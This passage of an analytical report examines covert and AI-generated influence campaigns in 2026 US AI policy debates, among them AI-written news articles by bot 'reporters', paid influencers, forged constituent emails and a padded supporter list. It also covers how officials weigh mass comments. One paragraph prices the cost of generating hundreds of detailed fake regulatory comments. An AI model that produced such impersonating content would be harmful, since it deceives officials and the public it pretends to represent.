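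OpenAI sells AI and needs data centres, and X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that need them too. For both companies, foreign interference is a more comfortable explanation for opposition to data centres than high electricity bills. That interest makes OpenAI's low rating of the campaign more believable, because a company that wanted to blame China would have had reason to exaggerate the campaign's reach. OpenAI also acknowledges that the operators exploited existing concerns.

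The opposition is real. Walker cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from an earlier survey in February and March. The posts that Linvill found cannot explain the rise, because they had stopped before the earlier survey began.

### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen" asking for comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin thought the email was odd and forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, a critic of the AI industry who runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies and publishes Model Republic. Johnston (2026) concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent. In February,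 Chen had also asked PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI systems, to respond to an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

Johnston ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, the detector that the Technology Policy Institute used on FCC comments. It classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and the other three articles as written by people. The site's code, which anyone could read in a browser, is better evidence than the detector's results. It included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Software also reviewed each draft and listed its faults. Someone typically dealt with the list in 44 seconds and published the article ten seconds later. The software's overall verdict on 42 of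 the 94 articles was still "needs_revision".

It is less clear who was behind the site. Only four posts on X had linked to it. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Novus lists the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that opposes many state AI laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of the super PAC's largest donors.

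None of these connections shows that anyone passed on money or instructions. Landymore fairly calls the connection to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising" in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. Only 14 of the articles, about 15%, were about AI. Others favoured drug companies, the cryptocurrency industry and Republican candidates for the Senate, which suggests a public relations firm serving several clients.

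Leading the Future partly confirmed the story. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, the super PAC said that it had not known about Acutus, that a "third-party vendor" appeared to have used the platform without permission, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. If so, a contractor did use Acutus, but we don't know whether anyone at the super PAC wanted this. The internet providers' fake comments in 2017 also came through contractors.

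OpenAI denies any part in it. The company's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that it has not given money to any super PAC, that Brockman supports Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations". It also says that groups working on AI policy should not use tactics like astroturfing.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* questions this account. A month before OpenAI's statement, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the super PAC's nonprofit arm, texted the publication that four entities funded his work and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Both OpenAI and Leading the Future said that was wrong. Leamer may have been counting Brockman's $25 million as OpenAI's money, as many people in Washington apparently do. Even if OpenAI had paid, that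 would not show that it knew about Acutus.

Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported in August that Acutus had attracted almost no traffic and had published nothing new since Johnston's article. But the site may also have been meant for AI systems. Its operators had invited AI companies' software to collect the articles and added a file for language models that described the site as "independent journalism". If a chatbot relied on that description, the articles could influence its answers even though few people visited the site. Johnston found no evidence that this had happened.

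### Influencers and anonymous accounts

Paying people who already have an audience works better than building a news site from nothing. In spring 2026 a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video warning about China's progress in AI. The agency also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she wrote about the offer in WIRED. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from another critic of the industry, reprints parts of her article. Two parenting influencers, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, had posted videos about the importance of building AI in America. Both labelled the videos as advertisements, but neither said who had paid for them.

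Lorenz and Johnston then connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI. "John Doomer" posed as one of those people and posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". According to Transformer, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed.

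An invented extremist like John Doomer may be more harmful than an invented supporter, because it gives officials an excuse to dismiss real critics. But John Doomer doesn't seem to have reached many people. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that almost everyone who shared the accounts' posts was connected to the super PAC.

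The largest known influencer operation focused mostly on chips and on attacking AI companies as "woke". Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had promoted articles about AI in at least two dozen campaigns over more than a year. Several campaigns favoured the chipmaker Nvidia, for example by praising its sales to China. Most of the posts had no disclosure of payment.

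The evidence comes from the links, which sent readers through a tracking address before they reached the article. That address seems to belong only to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. This is strong evidence that the firm ran the campaigns and fairly good evidence that it paid the influencers. It is much weaker evidence about who paid the firm, which has many clients and declined to comment. Three of the promoted articles even urged caution about AI.

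Influencers have also campaigned against particular bills. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* describes seven posts in February against a Florida bill to regulate large data centres. Five conservative accounts with 292,000 to 2 million followers each published them within 27 hours, ending the night before a committee vote. All seven warned about higher taxes or costs, and most said the bill would destroy jobs and betray Trump's agenda.

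A month earlier, more than a dozen accounts had attacked a federal bill on chip exports, the AI OVERWATCH Act, also within 27 hours, and two of them made the same typing error. A shared error is good evidence that people copied from the same text, but it doesn't show that anyone paid them. Johnston suspects a firm called Influenceable, which some of the same accounts had apparently worked with before, but says he has no "smoking gun". The Florida campaign achieved little at first, as the committee approved the bill 24 to 1.

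Fake accounts also took part in the debate over chips, posting thousands of times in favour of Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and against export controls. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published in November, traces the accounts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. The posts do not prove that Nvidia hired the operation.

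### A dollar a name

Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reported that Build American AI was also promoting a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, after spending $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to find them. That is $1.00 to $1.20 a name. The advertisements had 10 million to 12 million views, so roughly one view in 20 led to a name on the list. Leading the Future's leaders later put the list at nearly a million. Neither organisation addressed Transformer's questions about the campaign.

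Many of the supporters appear to be real, but it is hard to tell what they support. Some advertisements asked people to help America "beat China". Another said that "Congress must act now", which a reader could easily take as a call for stricter rules. Yet the letter that the group's website provides for supporters to send to legislators says, "let's clear away unnecessary regulations." Someone who joined because they wanted Congress to restrain AI companies would be surprised to find their name associated with that letter.

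Half a million people is only about one American adult in 500. A legislator who hears the number without knowing the cost or what the advertisements said could mistake those people for a popular movement.

Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, called the list "vaporware", a word for software that a company announces but never delivers. Carson is not a neutral judge, because his group supports stricter rules and competes with Leading the Future for influence. The group also describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor at the time of Transformer's article was Anthropic, a technology company then worth $380 billion.

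A list like this can be useful even if few of its members do anything. Transformer compares it to Stand With Crypto, a group created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The group graded politicians on their support for the industry and organised local chapters. It let the industry point to ordinary voters instead of a few rich executives, so politicians found it harder to dismiss the industry's demands without seeming to dismiss their own constituents.

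### AI safety groups and data centre opponents

Groups that warn about AI also pay influencers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes several examples. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that got 1.8 million views. The videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 in total. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley required members to devote 60% of their posts over eight weeks to AI's effects on society.

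The organisers discussed all this openly with a reporter, and the article gives no sign that they hid payments or invented supporters. But it does not say how each video was labelled, and viewers need to know who paid for a video just as much when the sponsor is a charity. It is also hard to tell how far a presenter shares a sponsor's views. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode for ControlAI, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He may well have believed everything in the video without sharing ControlAI's main fear.

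People who favour lighter regulation have made much larger accusations. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported a claim by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning Americans against the technology. According to the Inquirer, wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety over a decade. But most of it went on grants and nonprofits that tried to persuade elite institutions, which is neither secret nor fake participation.

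The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses safety groups of building a fake grassroots movement to win over conservatives. It describes a declaration on AI whose signatories included the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. But it accepts that their scepticism may be genuine, and says the organisers "didn't build these views". If so, the organisers asked people who already agreed with them to sign, which is how most coalitions begin.

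OpenAI has suggested that rivals may be funding some of the advocacy groups that criticise it. The groups deny ties to Musk or Meta, and The Decoder quotes Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, calling any such suggestion "false and a distraction". Secret funding would matter to an official weighing a group's advice, but the group's members would still be real people.

The clearest fakes on this side are some of the signatures on the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The early list of signatories included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said publicly that he had not signed the letter and did not agree with it. Pranksters are more likely than the institute to have added the false names, because its website at first did little to check who was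 signing and it had little reason to forge names that their owners would immediately disown. The names embarrassed the campaign, although thousands of other people had signed sincerely.

Fake opposition to data centres has mostly come from people impersonating opponents, such as the Chinese operators and the creator of John Doomer. The closest that real opponents have come to a suspicious campaign is the group of Project Jupiter comments from 17 internet addresses, and those may be innocent. Opponents have also won in public votes, where fake supporters don't help. The Tech Oversight Project reports that 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres.

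The known cases of hidden campaigning therefore come mostly from China and from people who want less regulation. This is only weak evidence that AI safety groups behave better, because the Midas Project, which uncovered most of the industry's campaigns, supports AI safety itself and has much less reason to investigate its allies. An organisation with the opposite politics that examined source code as patiently might find different cases.

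### How much of it was fake

Few of the cases fail every test of fake participation, and several involved real people who knew what they were doing.

| Case | What was false or hidden | AI's part | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| China-linked posts on data centres | The people, their number and the organiser | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | No engagement for at least 59 accounts |
| The Wire by Acutus | The reporters and the organiser | Wrote most articles, apparently requested interviews | Four links on X |
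| "John Doomer" | The person, the belief and the organiser | Not established | Mostly the super PAC's associates |
| Parenting influencers | The sponsor's name | None known | One had 412,000 followers |
| Urban Legend campaigns | Probably payment and the sponsor | Not needed | More than 80 influencers |
| Build American AI's list | Possibly the belief | None known | More than 500,000 names |
| 2023 letter | Consent | Not needed | Seen by many, quickly disowned |

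The campaigns that reached a large audience relied on money and real people. AI was essential only to Acutus, where it replaced a newsroom, and almost nobody read the result. For the Chinese operators, AI was a convenience. Either a language model or an influencer with a list of talking points could have reworded the Florida posts.

This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that machines have already taken over the debate about AI. But it also means that better bot detection would miss most of the deception. The parenting influencers, for example, are real people. A law requiring them to name their sponsor would help more, if it were enforced.

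### What the known cases leave out

The campaigns that became public were mostly careless. Acutus left its editing system in code that anyone could read, and its invented reporter wrote to AI policy professionals. Build American AI's agency pitched the secret campaign to a journalist. Urban Legend seems to have sent all its clients' links through one address. A more careful organiser could easily avoid each of these mistakes.

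If careless campaigns are easier to catch, the known cases could give a very misleading picture of covert campaigns. The real numbers are unknown, but suppose there are 20 campaigns, ten careless and ten careful, and investigators catch 80% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. They would find eight careless campaigns and one careful one. Anyone who looked only at those nine would conclude that almost everyone who runs a covert campaign is careless, although half are careful.

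The low engagement is similarly hard to interpret, because it may reflect X's quick suspensions as much as the operators' lack of skill. Each of the accounts that Linvill found posted two or three times before X suspended it, and he thinks X probably acted before any of them could gather followers. An account that survived for two years while posting about recipes and local football would have a better chance of being heard on data centres. The Chinese operators seem to have understood this, since one of the work reports they asked ChatGPT to edit recommended building believable everyday personas on Facebook and keeping backup accounts.

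Popularity can also expose a fake account, because more people have the chance to notice something wrong with it. This makes it less likely that a fake movement with millions of followers has gone unnoticed. DiResta gives older evidence on reach from six networks linked to China and Iran that Twitter caught targeting the 2022 American midterm elections. About 84% of their 705,864 tweets received no likes, but one received more than 31,000 engagements. Most such operations probably fail, but a few posts can succeed, and an average may not show them.

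Outsiders are now less able to check platforms' claims about covert networks. Twitter used to give researchers the posts from networks it removed, and DiResta's group at Stanford published more than 70 analyses of such takedowns on various platforms before it closed under political pressure. She has a personal stake in defending that work, but her complaint about X's announcement is reasonable, because X did not say how many people had seen the 200 accounts' posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. Linvill could partly answer the first question only because Clemson had kept its own copies of the posts.

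OpenAI caught the Chinese operators because they used ChatGPT, so the company could read their instructions and work reports. OpenAI found this ironic, since its earlier research suggested that such operations prefer Chinese models they can download and run themselves. When operators run a model themselves, no AI company sees their requests.

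## Whether officials act on fake input or dismiss real input

Officials who receive fake input can mistake it for the public's view, or grow suspicious and give real people's input less weight. Most of the direct evidence is about the first problem, and the largest experiment took place in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

### Letters to state legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, wanted to know whether American state legislators would treat AI-written letters as real mail. Students wrote a left-wing and a right-wing letter on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave these 12 letters as examples to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, and had it write 100 letters for each position on each issue, according to Blackwood (2023), *Lawmakers struggle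 to differentiate AI and human emails*.

According to Kreps and Kriner in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, a program alternated between student-written and AI-written emails and sent 32,398 of them to about 7,200 legislators, or four or five each. Legislators replied to 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of the AI's. If the emails were split evenly between the two kinds, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points. Offices treated the AI emails slightly worse, but a forger could have made up the difference in replies by sending about 12% more of them.

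The results varied by issue. The two kinds of letters had almost identical reply rates on gun control and health. The AI letters had a higher reply rate on education, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Their reply rate was around four percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

A reply shows that an office thought a letter deserved an answer, but not that the legislator changed a vote or that anyone recorded the writer's opinion. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because an office might log every letter for or against a bill and answer none of them.

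The students' letters did not come from constituents either, so the experiment compared two kinds of fake letter and did not measure how offices would have treated a fake letter next to a real one. Each legislator also received only a few emails over a year, whereas a forger would probably send hundreds in a week.

Some legislators said afterwards that they spotted fakes because many of the letters lacked local detail. A few represented districts so small that they could tell a letter was fake from the name alone. One letter paired a woman's name with a man's role: "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Current models rarely make that mistake, and a forger can easily tell them to mention a local school. Members of Congress represent far more people and will seldom recognise a name. Some of their staff now use AI to sort constituents' mail, according to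 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), and the software won't recognise names either.

Officials can also expose a forgery by replying to it, but only if the forger used a real person's email address. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes two county commissioners in North Carolina who answered emails supporting a gas pipeline. The constituents wrote back that they had not sent them.

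### How the EPA answers mass comments

Federal agencies have more practice than state legislators at handling large volumes of mail. Steven Balla, a political scientist at George Washington University, and colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Balla told Congress in *Fake It Till They Make It* (2020) that environmental groups, unions and progressive organisations had sponsored 75% of the campaigns, and regulated industries such as farming and energy 25%. Most campaigns stated support or opposition and little else. The EPA usually gave each campaign one collective answer, but replied separately to each argument in a stand-alone comment.

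GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) gives figures from an early version of the research, which compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and other organisations. The EPA acknowledged about four in five of each, but it referred to the organisations' comments an average of 14 times and to the campaigns three times. The researchers also compared what commenters asked for with how the rules changed, on five points such as which businesses a rule covered and when they had to comply. The requests matched the changes 42% of the time for organisations and 26% for campaigns.

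These percentages measure how often the EPA's decisions agreed with comments, which doesn't show that the comments influenced the decisions. If the EPA had already decided to postpone a deadline, every comment that asked for a postponement would still count as a match. Companies often asked for lighter requirements or more time, while most campaigns wanted stricter rules, so the gap between the two groups may partly reflect which requests were easier to grant.

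*Policy Influence*, a study of lobbying in federal rulemaking, argues against treating form letters and technical comments as rivals. The Sierra Club's lawyers may file a long comment while its digital team collects form letters, and the letters may help the lawyers. The study therefore looked at whether whole coalitions got what they wanted. It found little evidence that public pressure campaigns helped directly, but coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, and members were more likely to get involved when groups had mobilised the public.

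Fake comments could therefore influence an agency through Congress even if the agency's staff ignored them. This route seems to favour business, because legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions even though public interest groups ran most of the campaigns.

According to the EPA research, the agency gives little weight to large numbers of commenters, real or fake. That is reassuring about fakes but discouraging about the public, since most of the people in these campaigns were presumably real.

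### Why a padded headcount might not matter

Sceptics argue that adding fake names should change very little because regulators weigh reasons. Herz thinks that 50,000 identical submissions are, in most cases, no different from one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view when it replied to several campaigns. In a passage that *Policy Influence* quotes, it said that a rough count might show how interested the public was, but that it had to decide on the facts and the law.

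The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, found that agencies agreed with fewer than two in five requests for substantive changes in comments on major rules, and that it made no difference whether several commenters had raised the same issue. Balla and his co-authors, in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, knew of no evidence that such comments had done widespread substantive harm to particular rules or to the rulemaking system.

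This argument is strong for federal agencies that behave like the EPA, at least as they were before language models became common. The EPA data come from the 2010s, and Balla and his co-authors interviewed agency staff in 2020. Forgers in that period mostly added to the number of comments rather than offering reasons, because reasons took effort to write.

AI can write large numbers of comments that give reasons. The EPA campaigns' comments averaged 223 words, and the agency referred to longer ones more often. One consumer group's comment on the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era limit on power plants' carbon emissions, contained 16 pages of data, analysis and recommendations. At the GPT-6 Luna price, generating 16 pages (about 8,000 words) would cost roughly half a cent. Someone could send an agency 500 such comments for less than $3, each from an invented small business. Because each comment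 would have its own cost figures, the agency could not answer them all with one paragraph.

Pierce's answer is that an agency can check a comment no matter who sent it. That works for data and analysis, but much of what the public knows comes from experience. A regulator writing a rule on automated lending would find it hard to check whether software had refused loans to 300 people who said it had. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends mass comments, says that they improve decisions "when relevant and genuine". A regulator can tell from reading a comment whether it is relevant, but not whether it is genuine.

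The other reply is that many officials are not federal regulators. Legislators and elected local boards have to please voters, and permit offices can consider the volume of public input, as New Mexico's did with Project Jupiter.

### What moved the air board

The board of Southern California's air district includes mayors, council members and county supervisors, so it is a better test of whether volume matters. It voted seven to five in June 2025 to reject the fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails sent through the CiviClick platform. Agency insiders told reporters that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the decision, according to an article carried by Government Technology. Matt Klink, who ran the campaign, said in Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California* that they made "a massive difference in turning the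 tide". But the insiders were unnamed, and Klink was speaking in a sponsored article that promoted his supplier.

AI may not have been involved. Takemura reports that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using it in this campaign. Takemura also reports that the air district had contacted 172 of the supposed senders, so the five who replied were less than 3% of them.

The members who voted no mostly talked about money. Janet Nguyen, an Orange County supervisor, opposed "punishing the very people we serve", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *On 7-5 vote, AQMD rejects gas appliance surcharge* (2025). V. Manuel Perez cited the burden on homeowners and small businesses in a statement from his office, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, sounded more torn. She said that the board had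 a duty to cut pollution but that "poverty is a health issue, too", according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

Carlos Rodriguez of Yorba Linda came closest to citing public pressure. He said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town" over the rules, according to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025). In these accounts of the meeting, no member gave the number of emails as a reason. This is weak evidence that the emails had no effect, because a politician frightened by them would probably still talk about the price of water heaters.

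Two of the seven had themselves been campaigning against the rules. A legislator's letter, *Adopt Resolution by Supervisor Nguyen* (California Assembly District 72, 2025), shows that by 19 May Nguyen was sponsoring a county resolution asking the air district to delay or withdraw the rules. After the vote, Nguyen and Rodriguez wrote in *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (Orange County Board of Supervisors, District 1, 2025) that they had "immediately" known their constituents opposed the rules and had then "worked hard to get the message out and galvanize concern".

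The emails are unlikely to have changed those two votes. To decide the outcome, they would have had to change the votes of at least two of the other five opponents, because one more vote in favour would have produced only a tie, and a tied motion normally fails. They may have done so, but there is no public record of how the five meant to vote before the emails arrived.

The emails were also only one of several pressures on the board, all pushing in the same direction at the same time:

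- Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, threatened to take the board to court if it penalised gas appliances.
- A coalition that included SoCalGas, the country's largest gas utility, persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules.
- Many speakers at the board's six-hour meeting objected to the cost.
- A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.

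A board member's worry about cost could have come from an email, a mayor, the gas company or a neighbour. Nguyen and Rodriguez wrote that the board had not rejected a rule against its staff's advice for more than 25 years, so something unusual probably affected the vote. But a threat from a federal prosecutor is at least as unusual as 20,000 emails. The emails may well have mattered, but the evidence is not enough to tell how much.

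The San Francisco Bay Area's air board reached a different result after reporters revealed that its members had received forged emails. In November 2026, it kept its rule on gas water heaters but delayed it by a year and exempted low-income owners and homes without enough space or electrical capacity. The board's chair, Lynda Hopkins, said in the Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026) that the new version "reflects what we heard".

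Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, suggests that the emails contributed to the delay, because staff recommended it after noting the local opposition. Green says that concerned locals did not write or send any of the 85 known emails, but only ten people are known to have disowned theirs. The Chevron money arrived in the second quarter of 2026, after the emails, which Takemura dates to 2025. Real residents also worry about the cost of a new water heater, so the board might have made the same changes without the forged emails. Learning about the forgeries did not lead the board to dismiss complaints about cost.

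### Calling real opposition fake

Discounting means giving all public input less weight because some of it may be fake. Officials who do this are easier to manipulate through the liar's dividend, the benefit someone gains by calling genuine evidence or opposition fake.

For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals and of responses the researchers had invented for the politicians involved. Politicians who called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. Calling the story misinformation worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

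Comments and letters are also text, so the result makes it plausible that calling them fake would work. But the participants were judging politicians accused of misconduct, while an official who doubts a letter is judging a constituent. The official can also phone the constituent to check, which the participants could not do with witnesses to a scandal.

Evidence about officials is much harder to find. A direct test would be to send legislators' staff the same letters with and without a warning about AI campaigns, then compare how they recorded the writers' views. Kreps and Kriner's experiment didn't test this because it didn't vary what the offices knew about AI. The closest measurement comes from Freelancer.com, where employers gave less weight to well-tailored applications once AI could write them. Legislators may behave differently because the constituents who write to them can vote them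 out.

Kreps and Kriner advise legislators to rely more on district polls and town meetings, and to "discount the sheer volume of text" that used to indicate public attitudes. This is sensible advice for an office that can afford polls, but it would reduce the influence of someone who wrote sincerely and could not get to a meeting.

Campaigners have a motive to encourage doubt about the other side. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club said CiviClick's involvement "calls into question the validity of the opposition" to the Southern California rules. That goes too far, since two of the five people who answered the air district had sent their emails, and many other opponents spoke at the meeting. The district was more cautious and considered building a secure portal for comments.

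New Mexico's attorney general has come closer than any other official to discounting comments on a large scale, asking the state to set aside about 15,000 comments on Project Jupiter. Comments from real people who had sent a form letter would have gone uncounted, at least temporarily. But the attorney general gave specific reasons for each group of comments and asked for verification, which is much more careful than ignoring the docket.

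### The Utah protesters

In spring 2026, hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against the approval of the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality and the project's lead investor, then claimed he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". O'Leary later admitted he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation lawsuit, according to Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*.

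This was a clear attempt to collect a liar's dividend, but it came after the county had approved the project, so it can't explain the approval. The accusation could still have made later objections easier to ignore, or made people more reluctant to protest. It may equally have annoyed residents who knew the organisers. No one has measured these effects, and O'Leary is an investor, not an official who decides whose views count.

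Alethea, a security company in Washington that tracks online threats, made a more careful version of the foreign influence argument. Its analysis of the first half of 2026, the basis of a New York Times article in July, found pro-Kremlin accounts, Chinese state media and Iranian media spreading criticism of American data centres. Alethea warned that this activity, if "left unchecked", could lead to stalled permits and to projects "too politically toxic to finish". But when Richards asked about the effect so far, the company replied, "The analysis does not attempt to measure impact. To suggest so would be dishonest."

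Richards accepts that the accounts and posts exist, and finds some of them worrying, such as fake pages apparently run from Bangladesh, but criticises Alethea for grouping these with accurate material. For example, pro-Russian accounts had reposted thermal images of data centres from PBS, the American public broadcaster, and Chinese media had repeated reporting on electricity bills by Reuters and the New York Times, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea did not dispute this, and said that foreign actors often don't need to invent falsehoods.

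Richards is right that an official cannot judge from a repost in Moscow whether a Utah resident sincerely opposes a data centre. The resident may be worried about electricity bills after reading the same Reuters article that a Chinese editor read. To support its warning about stalled permits, Alethea would need evidence that the foreign posts persuaded people to oppose a project, and the company says it did not look for any. Its analysis can still help a platform find fake pages, but a county commissioner could not use it to decide which objectors to believe.

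### Which failure the evidence shows more clearly

The evidence that officials mistake fake input for real is much stronger than the evidence that fake input has changed a policy. If half of Kreps and Kriner's emails were AI-written, state legislators answered about 2,500 emails from people who did not exist. Outside any experiment, the two North Carolina commissioners answered forged emails that used real constituents' names. The air board's vote is the most likely example of a changed policy, but the board might have voted the same way without the emails.

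There is good evidence that interested parties accuse real opponents of being fake, but hardly any that officials believe them. This is probably partly because researchers can count the replies to a letter, but an official who skims past a real letter because it sounds like a chatbot leaves no record. Legislators' offices could already be discounting real letters regularly, and the cases here wouldn't show it.

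## Gradual disempowerment and the other ways people influence AI policy

If people who oppose a data centre can vote on the project, they don't need an official to believe their letters. Voters in dozens of American communities had such a vote in 2026, and nearly all of them got what they wanted. This is the strongest evidence against the fifth premise, that the public's other routes to policymakers do not make up for losing comment periods and polls.

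### Votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the largest wave of such votes on record according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). They had decided six others earlier in the year. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 results limited development and one favoured it. Some measures banned data centres or capped their power use, while others concerned zoning or required developers to win a public vote. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

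A small group can force such a vote. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures on each of two petitions were enough to put data centre bonds worth up to $55 billion on the ballot for 1 December. McCauley points out that the measures concern the project's financing, so defeating them would not directly stop it.

The results make Americans look more united than they are, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people have already organised against a project. In the University of Pennsylvania survey from August, 61% opposed new data centres in their area, a clear majority but far below 46 out of 47.

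Other routes have had mixed results. Protesters in Box Elder County, Utah, did not stop the Stratos Project, and New Mexico's supreme court rejected two challenges to Project Jupiter. According to Montminy's tracking, fights over data centres have also led to recall elections, in which voters can remove officials before their terms end. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won contract limits on how studios could use it.

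A town can refuse a building, but the developer may take the project to the next county. The town also can't decide how a company tests an AI model or how quickly companies automate their research. In the United States, rules on the technology itself mostly have to come from Congress, federal agencies or state legislatures, and the public seldom gets to vote on a particular bill.

### The bills in Congress

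By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable models). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
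|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

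It is hard to tell how much the public influenced these bills. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Until then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. If Bullock is right, they responded more to a new danger than to messages from the public.

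The public may have had more influence over what the bills leave out. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, though not necessarily because of this clause. None of the three newer bills contains a similar clause.

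Democrats will take control of Congress in January after winning the November midterm elections, but the result doesn't show what voters wanted done about AI. A voter chooses one candidate for reasons that may include prices, abortion and the president, and can't explain the choice on the ballot. Politicians who want to know what part AI played have to look at polls. Hashim and colleagues cite one, commissioned by their publication, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. They also cite articles by a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress urging their parties to address voters' worries about AI.

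Elections therefore can't fully replace feedback channels such as polls, because politicians use those channels to interpret election results. A party that believed a corrupted poll might conclude that the issue of AI had lost it no votes.

Congress has not yet passed a new law on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Meanwhile, the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

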